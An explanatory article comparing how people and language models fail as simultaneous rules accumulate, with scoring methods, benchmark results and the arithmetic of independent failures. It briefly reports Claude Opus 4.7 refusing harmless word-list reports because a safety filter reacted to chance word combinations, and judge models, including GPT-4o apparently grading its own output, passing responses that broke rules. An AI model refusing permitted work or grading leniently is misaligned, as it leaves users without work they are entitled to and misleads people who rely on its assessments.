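# Why rule-following gets worse as simultaneous constraints grow, in people and in language models

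## What does following many rules at once involve, and how is it scored?

People and language models (the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude) can often follow each of several rules on its own but break one when they all apply together, and this happens more often as the number of rules grows. Psychologists have measured the limits of human memory since the 1950s, and computer scientists began to measure rule-following in language models systematically in 2023. A rule is one requirement that a response or an action must meet. Papers on language models often call it a "constraint" or an "instruction."

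A writer might be asked for a short note thanking a neighbour for watering the garden, with four rules: use exactly three sentences, use no commas, include the word "tomatoes", and end with "See you soon." None of these rules is hard, but it is easy to write "Thank you for watering the garden, it looks lovely. The tomatoes are thriving. See you soon." That note follows three of the rules but contains a comma, which the same writer would probably have avoided if "no commas" had been the only rule.

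Psychologists give people a comparable task with spoken commands. In *Following instructions from working memory*, Jaroslawska, Gathercole and colleagues (2016) read commands aloud to sixty children aged seven to nine, who sat at a table with fifteen coloured objects. The sequences began with a single action ("Touch the red ruler") and grew by one action at a time, up to six. Suppose a child hears "Touch the red ruler and then pick up the yellow folder", but picks up the ruler and touches the folder. The researchers scored colours, objects and actions separately, so this child would get four points out of six. Scoring whole commands would give zero out of two. The score depends on what the scorer counts as one rule, so studies that count differently can seem to disagree.

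### The per-rule rate and the all-rules rate

Suppose a writer, human or machine, produces five versions of the thank-you note.

| Note | Three sentences | No commas | "tomatoes" | Ending | Rules met |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thank you for watering the garden. The tomatoes are thriving. See you soon. | yes | yes | yes | yes | 4 of 4 |
| Thank you for watering the garden, it looks lovely. The tomatoes are thriving. See you soon. | yes | no | yes | yes | 3 of 4 |
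| Thank you for watering the garden. Everything is thriving. See you soon. | yes | yes | no | yes | 3 of 4 |
| Thank you for watering the garden. The tomatoes are thriving. I owe you one. | yes | yes | yes | no | 3 of 4 |
| Thank you for watering the garden. The tomatoes are thriving. I owe you one. See you soon. | no | yes | yes | yes | 3 of 4 |

The per-rule rate is the average share of rules that the responses satisfy. Here it is 16 out of 20, or 80%. The all-rules rate is the share of responses that satisfy every rule. Only the first note does, so this rate is 20%.

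In symbols, take m responses with n rules each, and let sᵢⱼ be 1 if response i satisfies rule j and 0 if it does not. Then:

per-rule rate = (1/mn) Σᵢ Σⱼ sᵢⱼ

all-rules rate = (1/m) Σᵢ Πⱼ sᵢⱼ

The all-rules rate is strict because the lower formula takes a product, so a single zero gives the whole response a score of zero. The names of the two rates vary by paper. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) uses "instruction-level" and "prompt-level" accuracy, while *FollowBench* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) uses "soft" and "hard" satisfaction rates.

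Neither rate can be calculated from the other, because the all-rules rate depends on how the errors cluster as well as on how many there are. If all four slips had been in one note ("Thanks a lot, you saved my plants.") and the other four notes had been perfect, the per-rule rate would still be 80%, but the all-rules rate would be 80% too.

Medical audits show the same gap in ordinary human work. De Wet, McKay and Bowie (2012), in *Combining QOF data with the care bundle approach*, checked the records of nine general practices in the west of Scotland against lists of recommended care. The practices met each of the ten items on the diabetes list for between 83% and 98.5% of patients, but met all ten for only 58.4%. Practices generally did worse on longer lists, but which rules are on a list also matters. They met all three items on the kidney disease list for 69% of patients, and all four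 on the stroke list for 74%. *Adhering to a national surgical care bundle* reports that by 2014 hospitals met each of four precautions against wound infection in 82% to 96% of operations, and all four in 64%.

These figures are good evidence that the two rates differ in practice, but we can learn little from them about how many rules one person can follow at once. They describe teams and institutions, and some of the diabetes items, such as cholesterol below a set level, depend on the patient's body as much as on anyone's memory.

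### Separable and interacting rules

Separable rules each govern a different part of the response, so meeting one never limits how another can be met. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) uses only such rules in its test. The model receives a meaningless text and a list of rules, each requiring it to replace one word with another. If one rule changes every "lamp" to "river" and another changes every "stone" to "cloud", getting "river" right makes "cloud" neither easier nor harder. A model may still make more mistakes as the list grows, and its mistakes may come in clusters. But because the rules don't interfere with each other, Kutomanov can attribute any decline to the model.

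Interacting rules govern the same part of a response or decision, so the performer must consider them together. In the thank-you note, the compulsory farewell takes up one of the three sentences, the thanks and the tomatoes have to share the other two, and the ban on commas rules out some ways of joining them. At the extreme, rules conflict outright, as in Zhou and colleagues' example of a limit on paragraphs combined with a demand for fewer than 20 words. Test designers try to remove such conflicts, but Kutomanov points out that compatible rules still apply to the same text and that each new one shrinks the set of acceptable answers. When a model then fails, the cause could be a limit in the model or a harder task, and the score alone is not enough to tell which.

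Educational psychologists draw a similar line. Chen, Paas and Sweller (2023), in *A Cognitive Load Theory Approach to Defining and Measuring Task Complexity*, call the property "element interactivity". A student can learn that Na stands for sodium without a thought for chlorine, so the periodic table is long but not complex. Solving 3x = 9 is short, but a beginner has to take in the 15 symbols of the three-line solution together to understand it. Someone who knows algebra retrieves the whole move from memory, and most of the load disappears. For people, then, how much the parts of a task interact depends partly on what the person already knows. (A related measure, relational complexity, counts the variables that a person must relate at the same time in the hardest step of a task.)

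### Scoring by program and by judge model

To score thousands of responses, researchers usually automate the checking with either a verifier, a program that checks whether a response satisfies a rule, or a judge model, a language model that reads the rules and the response and judges whether each rule was met.

Verifiers go back to IFEval, a test that Zhou and colleagues published in 2023. Its 541 prompts use 25 types of rule that code can check, such as word counts, required and forbidden words, capital letters, and a fixed closing phrase. To check "exactly two bullet points", the program checks whether exactly two lines begin with an asterisk or a dash. OpenAI's GPT-4, the strongest model they tested, followed 83.6% of the rules and followed every rule in 76.9% of the prompts, though each prompt had only one to three rules.

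Scoring programs also make mistakes. If a prompt requires the ending "P.S. I do like the cake" and the model prints the sentence in bold, a simple text match can fail because of the formatting marks. Zhou and colleagues added a loose score, which strips such marks, drops the first or last line, tries combinations of these changes, and accepts the response if any version passes. The loose score accepts some good answers that the simple match would reject, but it also accepts some bad ones, since a response that is too long may pass once a line is removed. It raised GPT-4's all-rules rate by about two points.

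No program can tell whether a reply is funny or sounds like Shakespeare, so Jiang and colleagues used a version of GPT-4 to judge such rules in FollowBench (preprint 2023, conference version 2024). FollowBench starts with a plain request and adds one rule at a time, up to five. For example, it asks for five films, then five Chinese films, then five Chinese films released before 1990. The judge saw every stage and answered yes or no for each rule. On 100 sampled cases, it agreed with the majority of three human experts 88% of the time, while the experts agreed with one another 85% of the time. When the judge didn't see the earlier stages, its agreement with the experts fell to 79%. Programs and judges are both still in use. *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (2026) uses programs to score IFEval and a newer test with 58 types of rule, and a judge to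 score FollowBench.

Scoring with a verifier rather than a model judge can change the result a great deal. *When Instructions Multiply* (Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues, 2025) scored the same responses both ways on ManyIFEval, which extends IFEval to as many as ten compatible rules. At five rules, the share of responses that followed every rule was 0.574 according to the verifier and 0.815 according to the judge, GPT-4o. At ten rules, the shares were 0.213 and 0.657. The verifier's figures match those the study gives for GPT-4o's responses, so GPT-4o was apparently judging its own output.

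If the judge passed every response that the verifier passed, it would also have passed about 57% of the responses that the verifier failed at five rules, and about 56% at ten. Because many more responses failed at ten rules, the judge would have wrongly passed more of them. This hides part of the decline that the researchers wanted to measure. Between five and ten rules, the verifier shows a fall of 36 points, while the judge shows a fall of 16.

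Newer judges still have this problem. *MCJudgeBench* (Lee, Koh and colleagues, 2026) compared several of them with human labels, rule by rule. One item requires two grammatical sentences without the letter "e", and the response is "Sunlight glows on a still pond. A fox hops near a lone tree." The human labels mark the rules on sentence count and grammar as met, and the rule on the letter "e" as not met. Across 653 rules, commercial judges including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with the human labels 78% to 86% of the time. People had labelled 555 of those rules as met, so a judge that marked every rule as met would have agreed 85% of the time, and most of the judges did worse. They were weakest on rules that a response had only partly met, which they tended to mark as met.

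A verifier is therefore safer for plotting failures against the number of rules, but it limits the evidence mostly to rules about form, such as lengths, letters and layout.

### What happens inside the performer

Working memory is the small amount of information that a person can keep available while using it. Without rehearsal, its contents last 15 to 20 seconds, according to *Expanded taxonomies of human memory*. Psychologists once estimated that it holds about seven chunks, but have since lowered the estimate to about four. A chunk is whatever the person treats as one unit, so the word "dog" is three chunks to someone learning to read and one chunk to a fluent reader. In the most widely taught model, working memory has a store for sounds, a store for images, and a "central executive" that directs attention between them. The children in the ruler-and-folder experiment relied heavily on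 working memory because a spoken command is gone as soon as the experimenter stops talking.

A language model is in a different position, since the whole prompt remains available to it while it writes. It handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and produces one token at a time. At each step it gives every token w in its vocabulary a score z, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities:

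P(w) = exp(z_w/τ) / Σ exp(z_w′/τ)

The sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The temperature τ controls how random the choice is. Near zero, the model almost always picks the top-scoring token, and higher values make the other tokens more likely. The model adds the chosen token to the text and repeats the process. A rule such as "exactly three sentences" therefore has to affect the choice at every full stop, and "no commas" has to affect nearly every step. Many recent models first write out some reasoning, listing the rules and drafting a plan, but they generate that text in the same way.

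Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer represents each token as a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention lets a token draw on the tokens before it. The model compares a "query" computed from the current token with a "key" computed from each available token, turns the matches into weights that add up to one, and uses those weights to average a third set of numbers, the "values". A layer typically runs dozens of these operations, called heads, in parallel. Through attention, the words "no commas" in the prompt can influence a choice made two hundred tokens later. Psychologists use "attention" to mean a person's selective focus, and the shared word is not evidence that the two work alike.

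A transformer first learns to predict the next token in an enormous body of text. Post-training is the further training that teaches it to do what a user asks. Kutomanov recounts two early successes. One group trained a model on more than 60 tasks, each described by a written instruction, and it became much better at tasks it had never seen. Another group trained a model on examples written by people and then on people's ratings of its answers. Raters preferred the resulting model to one with a hundred times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). According to *MM-IFEval-Pro* (2026), more recent methods include preference optimization, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which uses a verifier's verdict as the reward. The same kind of program can therefore be used both to train a model and to test it.

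Researchers have proposed three explanations of why performance falls as rules accumulate. The capacity explanation is that a person or model can hold or relate only so many things at once. The attention explanation is that all the rules are available, but some have too little influence on the response. The training-distribution explanation is that combinations of many rules were rare in the person's or model's training or practice.

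## How quickly do language models fail as rules are added?

How quickly models fail depends heavily on the kind of rule. According to Arize's *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.5 can fit about 99% of 5,000 required words into a single business report. But in Vasileva's *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026), the same model was given seven rules of different kinds and broke at least one in more than half of its responses.

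### Hundreds of required words

*How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* (Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues, 2025) introduced IFScale, a test that asks a model to write a business report containing every word on a list. The researchers tested 20 models from seven providers. Each rule has the form "Include the exact word 'revenue'", and a program searches the report for that word, so "accountable" does not count if the list says "accountability". The researchers took 500 business terms from annual reports that American companies file with the government, after removing near-synonyms and variants of the same word. The lists ran from 10 to 500 words in steps of ten, and each model wrote five reports at each length. When a model refused, returned a bare list of words or wrote something incoherent, the researchers asked again, so the scores mostly come from reports that passed these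 checks.

The score is the share of required words that appear in the report, which is a per-rule rate. With 500 required words, the best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, included 68.9% of them. The table shows five of the models, with the approximate number of required words they included in parentheses.

| Model | 50 required words | 100 | 250 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 99.6% (50) | 98.4% (98) | 84.8% (212) | 68.9% (345) |
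| o3, high effort (OpenAI) | 99.6% (50) | 98.2% (98) | 97.8% (245) | 62.8% (314) |
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | 98.8% (49) | 95.4% (95) | 74.0% (185) | 48.9% (245) |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku (Anthropic) | 78.0% (39) | 43.4% (43) | 16.6% (42) | 8.5% (43) |
| Llama 4 Scout (Meta) | 54.4% (27) | 27.2% (27) | 9.3% (23) | 6.7% (34) |

Jaroslawicz and colleagues sort the declines into three shapes. In a threshold decline, the model is nearly perfect up to some number of words and then gets worse quickly, as o3 does somewhere after 250. In a linear decline, the score falls steadily, as with GPT-4.1. In an exponential decline, the score drops steeply at first and then levels off at around 7% to 15%, as with Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 4 Scout.

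These labels fit some models better than others. The researchers give Gemini 2.5 Pro as an example of a threshold decline, but it lost 14 points between 100 and 250 words and another 16 between 250 and 500. GPT-4.1 declined faster but in much the same pattern, losing 21 and 25 points over the same ranges.

Claude 3.5 Haiku included about 40 required words whether the list had 50 or 500, so its score fell from about 80% to 8%. Its curve is labelled exponential, but a constant number of words also produces a curve that drops steeply and then flattens. If that pattern continued, the score would keep falling on longer lists and never reach a floor. Haiku also took between 9 and 12 seconds per report at every list length in the table, so it probably wrote reports of about the same size each time and fitted in the words it could. Its curve may therefore reflect the length of its reports more than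 the number of rules it can follow.

OpenAI's o4-mini included about 217 words from lists of 250, but only about 172 from lists of 500. It spent an average of 436 seconds on the shorter lists and 29 seconds on the longer ones, so it probably did much less reasoning on the longer lists. A fixed limit on how many rules a model can follow would explain why the number of included words stops rising, but not why it falls.

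When models failed, they mostly left out required words. With 500 words to include, Llama 4 Scout omitted about 35 for each one it included in the wrong form. According to a judge model, most models' reports stayed coherent, but those from o3 and o4-mini did not. With a 500-word list, o3 wrote only about 1,500 tokens, so roughly every third word had to come from the list.

In a few cases, results also varied widely around the average. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick averaged 28% at 500 words, with a standard deviation of 40 points across its five reports.

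### The same test a year later

Laurie Voss repeated the test in May 2026 for Arize, a company that sells software for evaluating AI systems. Three of the original models were still available, and their new scores were within 3 points of the old ones on short lists and within about 10 points at 500 words. The original result was therefore sound. But newer models included all 500 words, and Voss had to expand the vocabulary to 10,000 words before they began to fail substantially.

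They then failed in different ways. DeepSeek V4 Pro behaved most like the older models. It began to omit words when the list reached about 750 and left out nearly half at 2,000. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 still included about half the words at 5,000, but it often returned a refusal instead of a report. Voss attributes the refusals to a safety filter that reacted to combinations of words such as "anthrax" and "cyanide", which longer lists were more likely to contain by chance. Removing suspicious words from the vocabulary reduced the refusals but did not end them.

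Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro did very well on lists of up to 5,000 words. On longer lists it often used its whole output allowance on reasoning and produced little or no report. GPT-5.5 did best, scoring about 99% up to 5,000 words except for a dip at 4,000. Beyond 5,000 its score fell, and it sometimes stopped partway and said the request was too large to complete. This looks like the threshold shape again, at a much higher word count. At these lengths, though, the score depends on safety filters, output limits and whether the model attempts the task at all, as well as on how well it keeps track of its rules.

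Arize describes the change as a tenfold improvement in a year, from a limit of 200 to 300 words to one of about 2,000. That is reasonable for the best models on this task, but DeepSeek V4 Pro began to fail at 750, which is closer to a threefold gain over the old limit. The evidence is also thin in places, because the whole project made 92 calls to GPT-5.5 and 56 to DeepSeek V4 Pro, including trial runs. Voss planned a formal paper with a fuller method. Arize also has a commercial interest in the subject. In its post, it presents long prompts as newly practical and then recommends its own software for checking whether models follow them.

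Required words are an easy kind of rule. When Harada and colleagues tested GPT-4o on one rule at a time, it included required keywords 98% of the time, but wrote the right number of sentences only 73% of the time and met a specific character count only 62% of the time. Voss acknowledges that success with required words is evidence, but not proof, that models will follow other rules. Even a report that included 99% of 5,000 required words would leave out 50, so it would count as a failure if the user needed every word.

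### Lists of mixed rules

In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) had five models write short essays under 10 to 160 rules and counted an essay as a success only if it followed every rule. Every prompt contained the same five types of rule about the essay's form: a range for the word count, an exact number of paragraphs, an exact first word, an exact closing sentence, and no exclamation marks. The other rules each required or banned a particular word. Each model wrote 160 essays for each number of rules, and a program checked them. The table gives the success rates.

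| Model | 10 rules | 20 | 40 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.8% | 75.0% | 23.8% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 91.9% | 82.5% | 31.2% | 1.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85.0% | 59.4% | 11.9% | 0% |
| Qwen 35B | 72.5% | 45.0% | 10.0% | 0% |
| Qwen 27B | 58.8% | 35.0% | 9.4% | 0.6% |

At 80 rules, the five models together produced four perfect essays out of 800. At 120 and 160 rules they produced none. Stricter scoring could explain most of the gap between these results and IFScale's much higher scores. GPT-4.1 included 95% of the words on IFScale's lists of 100, but it still left out about five words per report, and a report missing even one would not count as perfect.

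The mixture of rules also changes as the list grows. The five rules about form make up half of the list at 10 rules and only 3% at 160. The average rule therefore gets easier, so Eliav avoids comparing average per-rule rates across list lengths. Eliav also checked the five form rules separately and still found a collapse by 80 rules. The same five rules appeared at every list length, so the models had no extra chances to break them, and something about the longer lists made them harder to follow. The cause could have been a limit in the models or the extra required words, which all had to fit within the same word count.

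The length of the list mattered more than its format or placement. Eliav wrote the rules as plain text, as prose, as a table and with headings and bullets, and no format was best for every model. At 160 rules, moving the list from the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) to the user's message raised the per-rule rate for two models, lowered it for two others and had no clear effect on the fifth. The largest change was 8.7 points. Format had a large effect only on Gemini 3.5 Flash, whose per-rule rate at 40 rules was 18 points lower with prose than with plain text. Many of the affected responses contained a fragment of what seemed to be the model's own check of the rules instead of an essay.

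*Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (Purpura, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models with between 1 and 20 rules of the kind a company might set for its marketing emails or internal memos, such as keeping sentences under 25 words, supporting every claim, or replying in JSON (a format for structured data). Each model's score was the average share of rules it followed, and a rule counted as followed if the response at least half satisfied it. Scores moved up and down without a clear pattern between 7 and 15 rules, but nearly all the models' scores dropped distinctly beyond 15.

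Conflicts between particular rules, rather than a limit of about 15 rules, may explain this result. For example, the model Qwen3 tended to break the rule requiring a special marker at the start of the text when it followed the rule about JSON. Longer lists are more likely to include such a pair. The researchers drew every list from the same pool of 21 rules. If they drew the rules evenly, the chance that a list of n rules contains any particular pair is n(n − 1)/(21 × 20), which is about 5% for a list of five, 21% for a list of ten and 90% for a list of twenty.

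In *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale*, Elder, Duesterwald and Muthusamy (2025) tested language models with up to ten rules. Tension and conflict between the rules increased as more were added, and the researchers' measure of this conflict helped explain why performance fell.

### Rules that accumulate over a conversation

The tests so far gave models all the rules at once, but users often add rules during a conversation and expect the earlier ones to stay in force. Kutomanov reviews three tests of this. In MMMT-IF, from 2024, a model answers questions about images for up to 20 turns and is given up to six rules as it goes, such as a required word or a limit on sentence length. The per-rule rate, averaged over three models, fell from 81% at the first turn to 64% at the twentieth. Claude 3.5 Sonnet always followed a single rule, but when six were in force it followed 74% of them. Gemini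 1.5 Pro's rate fell from 68% to 40%.

Multi-IF, also from 2024, has only three turns, with one new rule at the second and another at the third. All 14 models still got worse with every turn. The accuracy of OpenAI's o1-preview fell from 87.7% to 70.7%. The models also increasingly broke rules they had followed earlier in the conversation.

In such tests, the conversation gets longer as rules are added, which makes the effects of length and rule count hard to separate. MMMT-IF partly separated them by repeating all the rules at the end of the input. This raised the per-rule rate by 22 points on average, even though the number of rules was the same, so much of the difficulty came from having the rules scattered through a long conversation.

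SEQUOR, from 2026, offers a better comparison because it includes conversations with just one rule. Its rules come from real conversations, and its tests run for 50 turns. With one rule, accuracy fell by more than 11% between the first turn and the last, so accuracy drops over a long conversation even when nobody adds a rule. It fell by more than 38% when several rules applied from the start, and by more than 40% when they were added one after another. The number of rules therefore seems to matter much more than whether they arrive together. When the user replaced a rule halfway through, accuracy returned to its starting level but then fell faster than before. SEQUOR uses a model to judge whether rules were followed, and such judges can miss broken rules, so the true declines might be larger.

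### Why a bare count of rules is misleading

GPT-5.5 can apparently cope with 5,000 rules in one test but fewer than seven in another, partly because the researchers count rules differently. One of the 36 kinds of rule in Vasileva's test is to include all the words on a given list. Vasileva counts the whole list as one rule, while IFScale counts each word separately, so the report with 5,000 required words would have only one rule by Vasileva's count.

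The two studies also use different measures. In Vasileva's test, GPT-5.5's all-rules rate first fell below 50% at seven rules, while the 99% in Arize's test is a per-rule rate. Comparing per-rule rates narrows the gap, but GPT-5.5's rate in Vasileva's test was still 84% with seven rules and 53% with twelve, far below 99% with 5,000.

The studies also differ in how much the models could write. Vasileva allowed most models 4,096 tokens per response, too few for 5,000 different words. The allowance can matter even for short answers, because some models use much of it on reasoning before they answer. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked tenth of the 15 models with 4,096 tokens and second with 16,384. DeepSeek V4 Pro's all-rules rate first fell below half at three rules in the main test, but at five with a larger allowance. Eliav switched off reasoning for the two Qwen models. Researchers who allow different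 amounts of reasoning can get different limits from the same model and the same rules.

The most important difference, though, is what the rules require. A required word has to appear only once, and it puts few constraints on the rest of the report. If the model still has 300 required words to include, it can write another paragraph. It could even work down the list, using two or three of the words per sentence, without ever handling more than a few rules at a time. The required words are therefore nearly separable rules, at least while the report can get longer.

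Many of Vasileva's rules apply to the whole response and interact. A prompt might demand exactly 50 words, with each sentence longer than the one before. If the third sentence is too short, the model can add a word to it, but then it has to remove a word elsewhere, and the fourth sentence may now be too short. Across all 15 models and all list lengths, responses contained the required words 80% of the time. They followed a rule to begin each sentence with the last word of the previous one only 30% of the time.

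Harder tasks can also make models follow rules less reliably. Kutomanov describes a 2026 experiment by Mittal in which models had to follow rules about form while doing tasks that ranged from answering a question to solving a chain of arithmetic problems. The models followed the rules 2% to 21% less often as the tasks got harder. Compliance fell most for rules about the end of the answer, by up to 50%, and hardly fell at all for bans.

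A count of rules is a more meaningful measure of load when the rules are alike and separable, as in Kutomanov's word-replacement test. GPT-4o mini could handle 37 or 38 of those rules and still make 95% of the replacements correctly. When the rules applied to every word in the text, leaving none to copy unchanged, the number dropped to 18 or 19. On IFScale, the same model included 94% of the required words when the list had ten. GPT-4o mini's limit at roughly the same level of accuracy is therefore about 10, 19 or 38 rules, depending on the task.

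## Do small errors multiply, or do the rules interfere with one another?

If a model breaks each rule 5% of the time, and its errors are independent, it will break at least one rule in about 64% of its responses to a list of twenty. This happens even if the longer list doesn't make the model worse at following any individual rule. To find out whether rules interfere with one another, researchers first have to account for this effect.

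### The independence baseline

Suppose a response satisfies the first rule with probability p₁, the second with probability p₂, and so on. If the successes are independent, meaning that satisfying one rule makes the others neither more nor less likely, then the probability of satisfying all n rules is the product:

P(all n rules) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

If each of n rules is followed independently at the same rate p, the rate of following all of them is pⁿ. Engineers use the same formula for a machine that stops when any one of its parts fails. With p at 0.95, the all-rules rate should be 0.77 for five rules, 0.60 for ten and 0.36 for twenty.

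In the five thank-you notes described earlier, each of the four rules held in four notes, so if failures were independent, we would expect 0.8⁴, or 41%, of notes to follow every rule. The actual rate was 20% when the failures were spread over four notes and 80% when they were all in one, which are the lowest and highest rates possible when four rules each hold 80% of the time. A rate above the 41% baseline means that failures cluster in the same responses, while a rate below it means that they are more spread out than chance would make them, as happens when following one rule tends to make another harder to follow.

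### How much multiplication explains

In ManyIFEval, the test of up to ten compatible rules, GPT-4o followed a rule 94% of the time when it was the only one given. At that rate, it would have followed all ten rules in 54% of its responses (0.94¹⁰), but Harada and colleagues found that it did so in only 21%. With ten rules, its success rate on each rule fell to 85%, and 0.85¹⁰ is 20%, which matches the observed 21% to within rounding.

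Multiplication at the original rate therefore accounts for about 40 of the 73 points that GPT-4o lost between one rule and ten. Nearly all the rest comes from the drop in the per-rule rate from 94% to 85%, which multiplication doesn't explain. The two effects also magnify each other, because that drop would matter little with one rule but cuts the chance of a perfect response by more than half with ten.

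The table repeats the calculation for six of the models. It gives two predictions for each, the one-rule rate raised to the tenth power and the ten-rule rate raised to the tenth power.

| Model | Rate with one rule | Per-rule rate with ten | Prediction from one-rule rate | Prediction from ten-rule rate | Actual all-rules rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini, high effort | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
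| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| GPT-4o | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.54 | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.66 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.39 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.06 | 0.02 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Qwen2.5-72B followed a single rule equally well, but when given ten rules, Claude followed all of them in 48% of its responses and Qwen in 2%. Almost all of that difference comes from how much each model's success rate per rule fell as rules were added.

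Most of the actual rates are slightly below the second prediction, probably because some rules are harder than others, as character counts were for GPT-4o. If a model follows one rule 100% of the time and another 60%, its average is 80% and the square of that is 64%, but the product of the two rates is 60%.

Harada and colleagues avoided this problem by multiplying the rules' individual rates together. Their predictions for ten rules missed by 34 points on average across six models when they used rates measured with one rule at a time, but by only 2 points when they used rates measured with all ten rules present. They found the same pattern on StyleMBPP, a coding test with up to six style rules, where the errors at six rules were 31 points and 1 point, respectively.

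This is good evidence that failures within a response are close to independent in these two tests. It doesn't show that the rules don't interfere with one another, because the rates were measured with all the rules present and so already include any interference. One of the StyleMBPP rules limits every line of code to 79 characters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet followed it 97% of the time on its own, but only 2% of the time alongside the other five rules, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's rate fell from 99% to 20%. The other rules require a licence notice and a description of each function, which may have added long lines of text. Claude still followed 80% of the six rules on average, but because it so rarely kept to the line limit, it followed all six only 1% of the time. The product formula predicts that 1% almost perfectly from the measured rates, but it doesn't explain why the rate for the line limit fell to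 2%.

Researchers sometimes attribute more of the decline to multiplying probabilities than multiplication can explain. *SWE-IF* (2025) reports that most advanced models satisfied every instruction in fewer than half of its coding tasks once a task had three or more instructions, and attributes this to probabilities multiplying. It notes that even the best models scored below 90% on a single instruction. But by multiplication alone, a model that follows a single instruction 90% of the time should still follow all three 73% of the time. Its success rate on a single instruction would have to be below about 79% for its rate on three to fall below half.

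### A larger test, with up to twelve rules

Vasileva's test of mixed rules, Constraint Saturation Evaluation, covers a wider range. Each of its 4,527 prompts asks for a short text on a given topic under 1 to 12 rules, drawn from 36 types. Some rules restrict the choice of words or letters. Others set the number or order of sentences, set the format, or require the response to include sums or puzzles. Programs did all the scoring, making 369,753 checks across 15 models.

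The design excludes some simple explanations. The rules are just as demanding on long lists as on short ones. A target word count, for example, is always between 40 and 60. Rules that are hard on their own are no more common on longer lists, and the order of the rules is random. Vasileva also screened out combinations that no response could satisfy, such as a ban on digits with a demand for exact numbers in digits. This check rejected about 32% of the random combinations of four rules and about 98% of those with twelve.

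The average per-rule rate for k rules was very close to

72.0% × 0.922ᵏ⁻¹

Each added rule therefore reduced the per-rule rate to about 92% of its previous value. Vasileva fitted the formula to lists of one to eight rules, and it predicted the rates for nine to twelve with an average error of 0.2 percentage points. The per-rule rate fell from about 71% with one rule to 41% with eight and 29% with twelve. The all-rules rate also started at about 71%, but fell to 5.7% with eight rules and 1.4% with twelve.

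The individual models behind the smooth average have very different curves. DeepSeek V4 Pro fell from 81% with one rule to 18% with five, while GPT-5.5 was still at 90% with five. Claude Opus 4.7 improved from 79% with one rule to 85% with three, then fell to 37% by twelve. The formula describes these models well as a group, but another group could have a different curve.

Some rules also held up much better than others. With four rules at once, the rule to start each sentence with the last word of the previous one was followed less than half as often as when it was given alone. Compliance with the rule to include required words never fell that far, even with twelve rules. Relative to the rate when each rule was given alone, compliance fell about twice as fast for rules about the structure and order of the text as for rules about which words or letters to use.

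Vasileva attributes this to how much continuous tracking a rule needs. The programs gave partial credit as well as a pass or fail, so a 48-word response earned 0.96 when the target was 50. A large gap between partial credit and the pass rate suggests that a model understood a rule but didn't keep to it throughout. For the rule that no word may appear twice, average partial credit was 79% and the pass rate was 28%. Across the 36 types, compliance tended to decay faster for rules with larger gaps (the correlation was −0.58).

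Vasileva infers that these rules use up a limited resource, but small errors multiplying within a single rule could produce the same result. A rule that applies to every word of a 50-word text can fail in 50 places. If the chance of a slip at each word rises from 1% to 2%, the pass rate falls from 61% to 36%. For a rule that can fail in only one place, the same rise lowers the pass rate from 99% to 98%. Neither explanation fits the ban on a particular letter. That rule also applies throughout the text, but its pass rate on lists of eight or more rules was still 95% of its rate when it was the only rule. Most models that broke it did so near the start of the response.

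### Are the failures independent?

To test for interference, Vasileva calculated how strongly the outcomes of each pair of rules went together, using a correlation called φ. If P(A) and P(B) are the rates for the two rules and P(A and B) is the share of responses that satisfy both, then

φ = [P(A and B) − P(A)P(B)] / √[P(A)(1 − P(A)) P(B)(1 − P(B))]

The correlation between two rules' outcomes is 0 when they are independent, positive when the rules tend to pass or fail together, and negative when one tends to pass when the other fails. Across 601 pairs of rules, the average was 0.067, and only one pair was below −0.05. Vasileva concluded that failures are nearly independent and that performance collapses because failures accumulate, rather than because the rules interfere with one another.

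Most of the rule pairs whose results were correlated depended on the same feature of the text. One rule requires five sentences whose first letters spell a word such as "DREAM", and another requires an exact number of sentences. A response with one sentence too many breaks both, and φ for this pair was 0.50. Purpura and colleagues also found strong positive correlations between rules with similar requirements. For DeepSeek-R1, the correlation between having a clear purpose and using unambiguous language was 0.87.

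However, the overall figures are far from what we would expect if the rules were independent. At eight rules the per-rule rate was about 41%, so independence would give an all-rules rate of about 0.08% (0.41⁸). The actual rate was 5.7%, some 70 times higher.

Part of the gap comes from pooling models that differ greatly. With eight rules, GPT-5.5 followed 80% of them and DeepSeek V4 Pro 12%. If a model's success on each rule were independent of its success on the others, GPT-5.5 would follow all eight 17% of the time, Claude Opus 4.7 about 4%, and each of the other thirteen models less than 1%. These predictions average 1.5%, which is far more than 0.08% but only about a quarter of the actual rate.

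Failures must therefore cluster within single models too, and the published rates confirm this. GPT-5.5 followed 85.8% of the rules on lists of six. If its failures were independent, it would have followed all six rules about 40% of the time, but it did so at least 50% of the time. The same calculation gives 33% for Claude Opus 4.7 with five rules and 37% for Gemini 3.1 Pro with three, and both models also followed every rule at least 50% of the time.

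Refusals are one cause, since a model that declines to write the text breaks most of the rules at once. Refusals made up about half of GPT-5.2's and GPT-5.4 Pro's failures on prompts that were possible to satisfy. Answers cut off by the output limit have a similar effect, which may be why DeepSeek V4 Pro did better with a higher limit.

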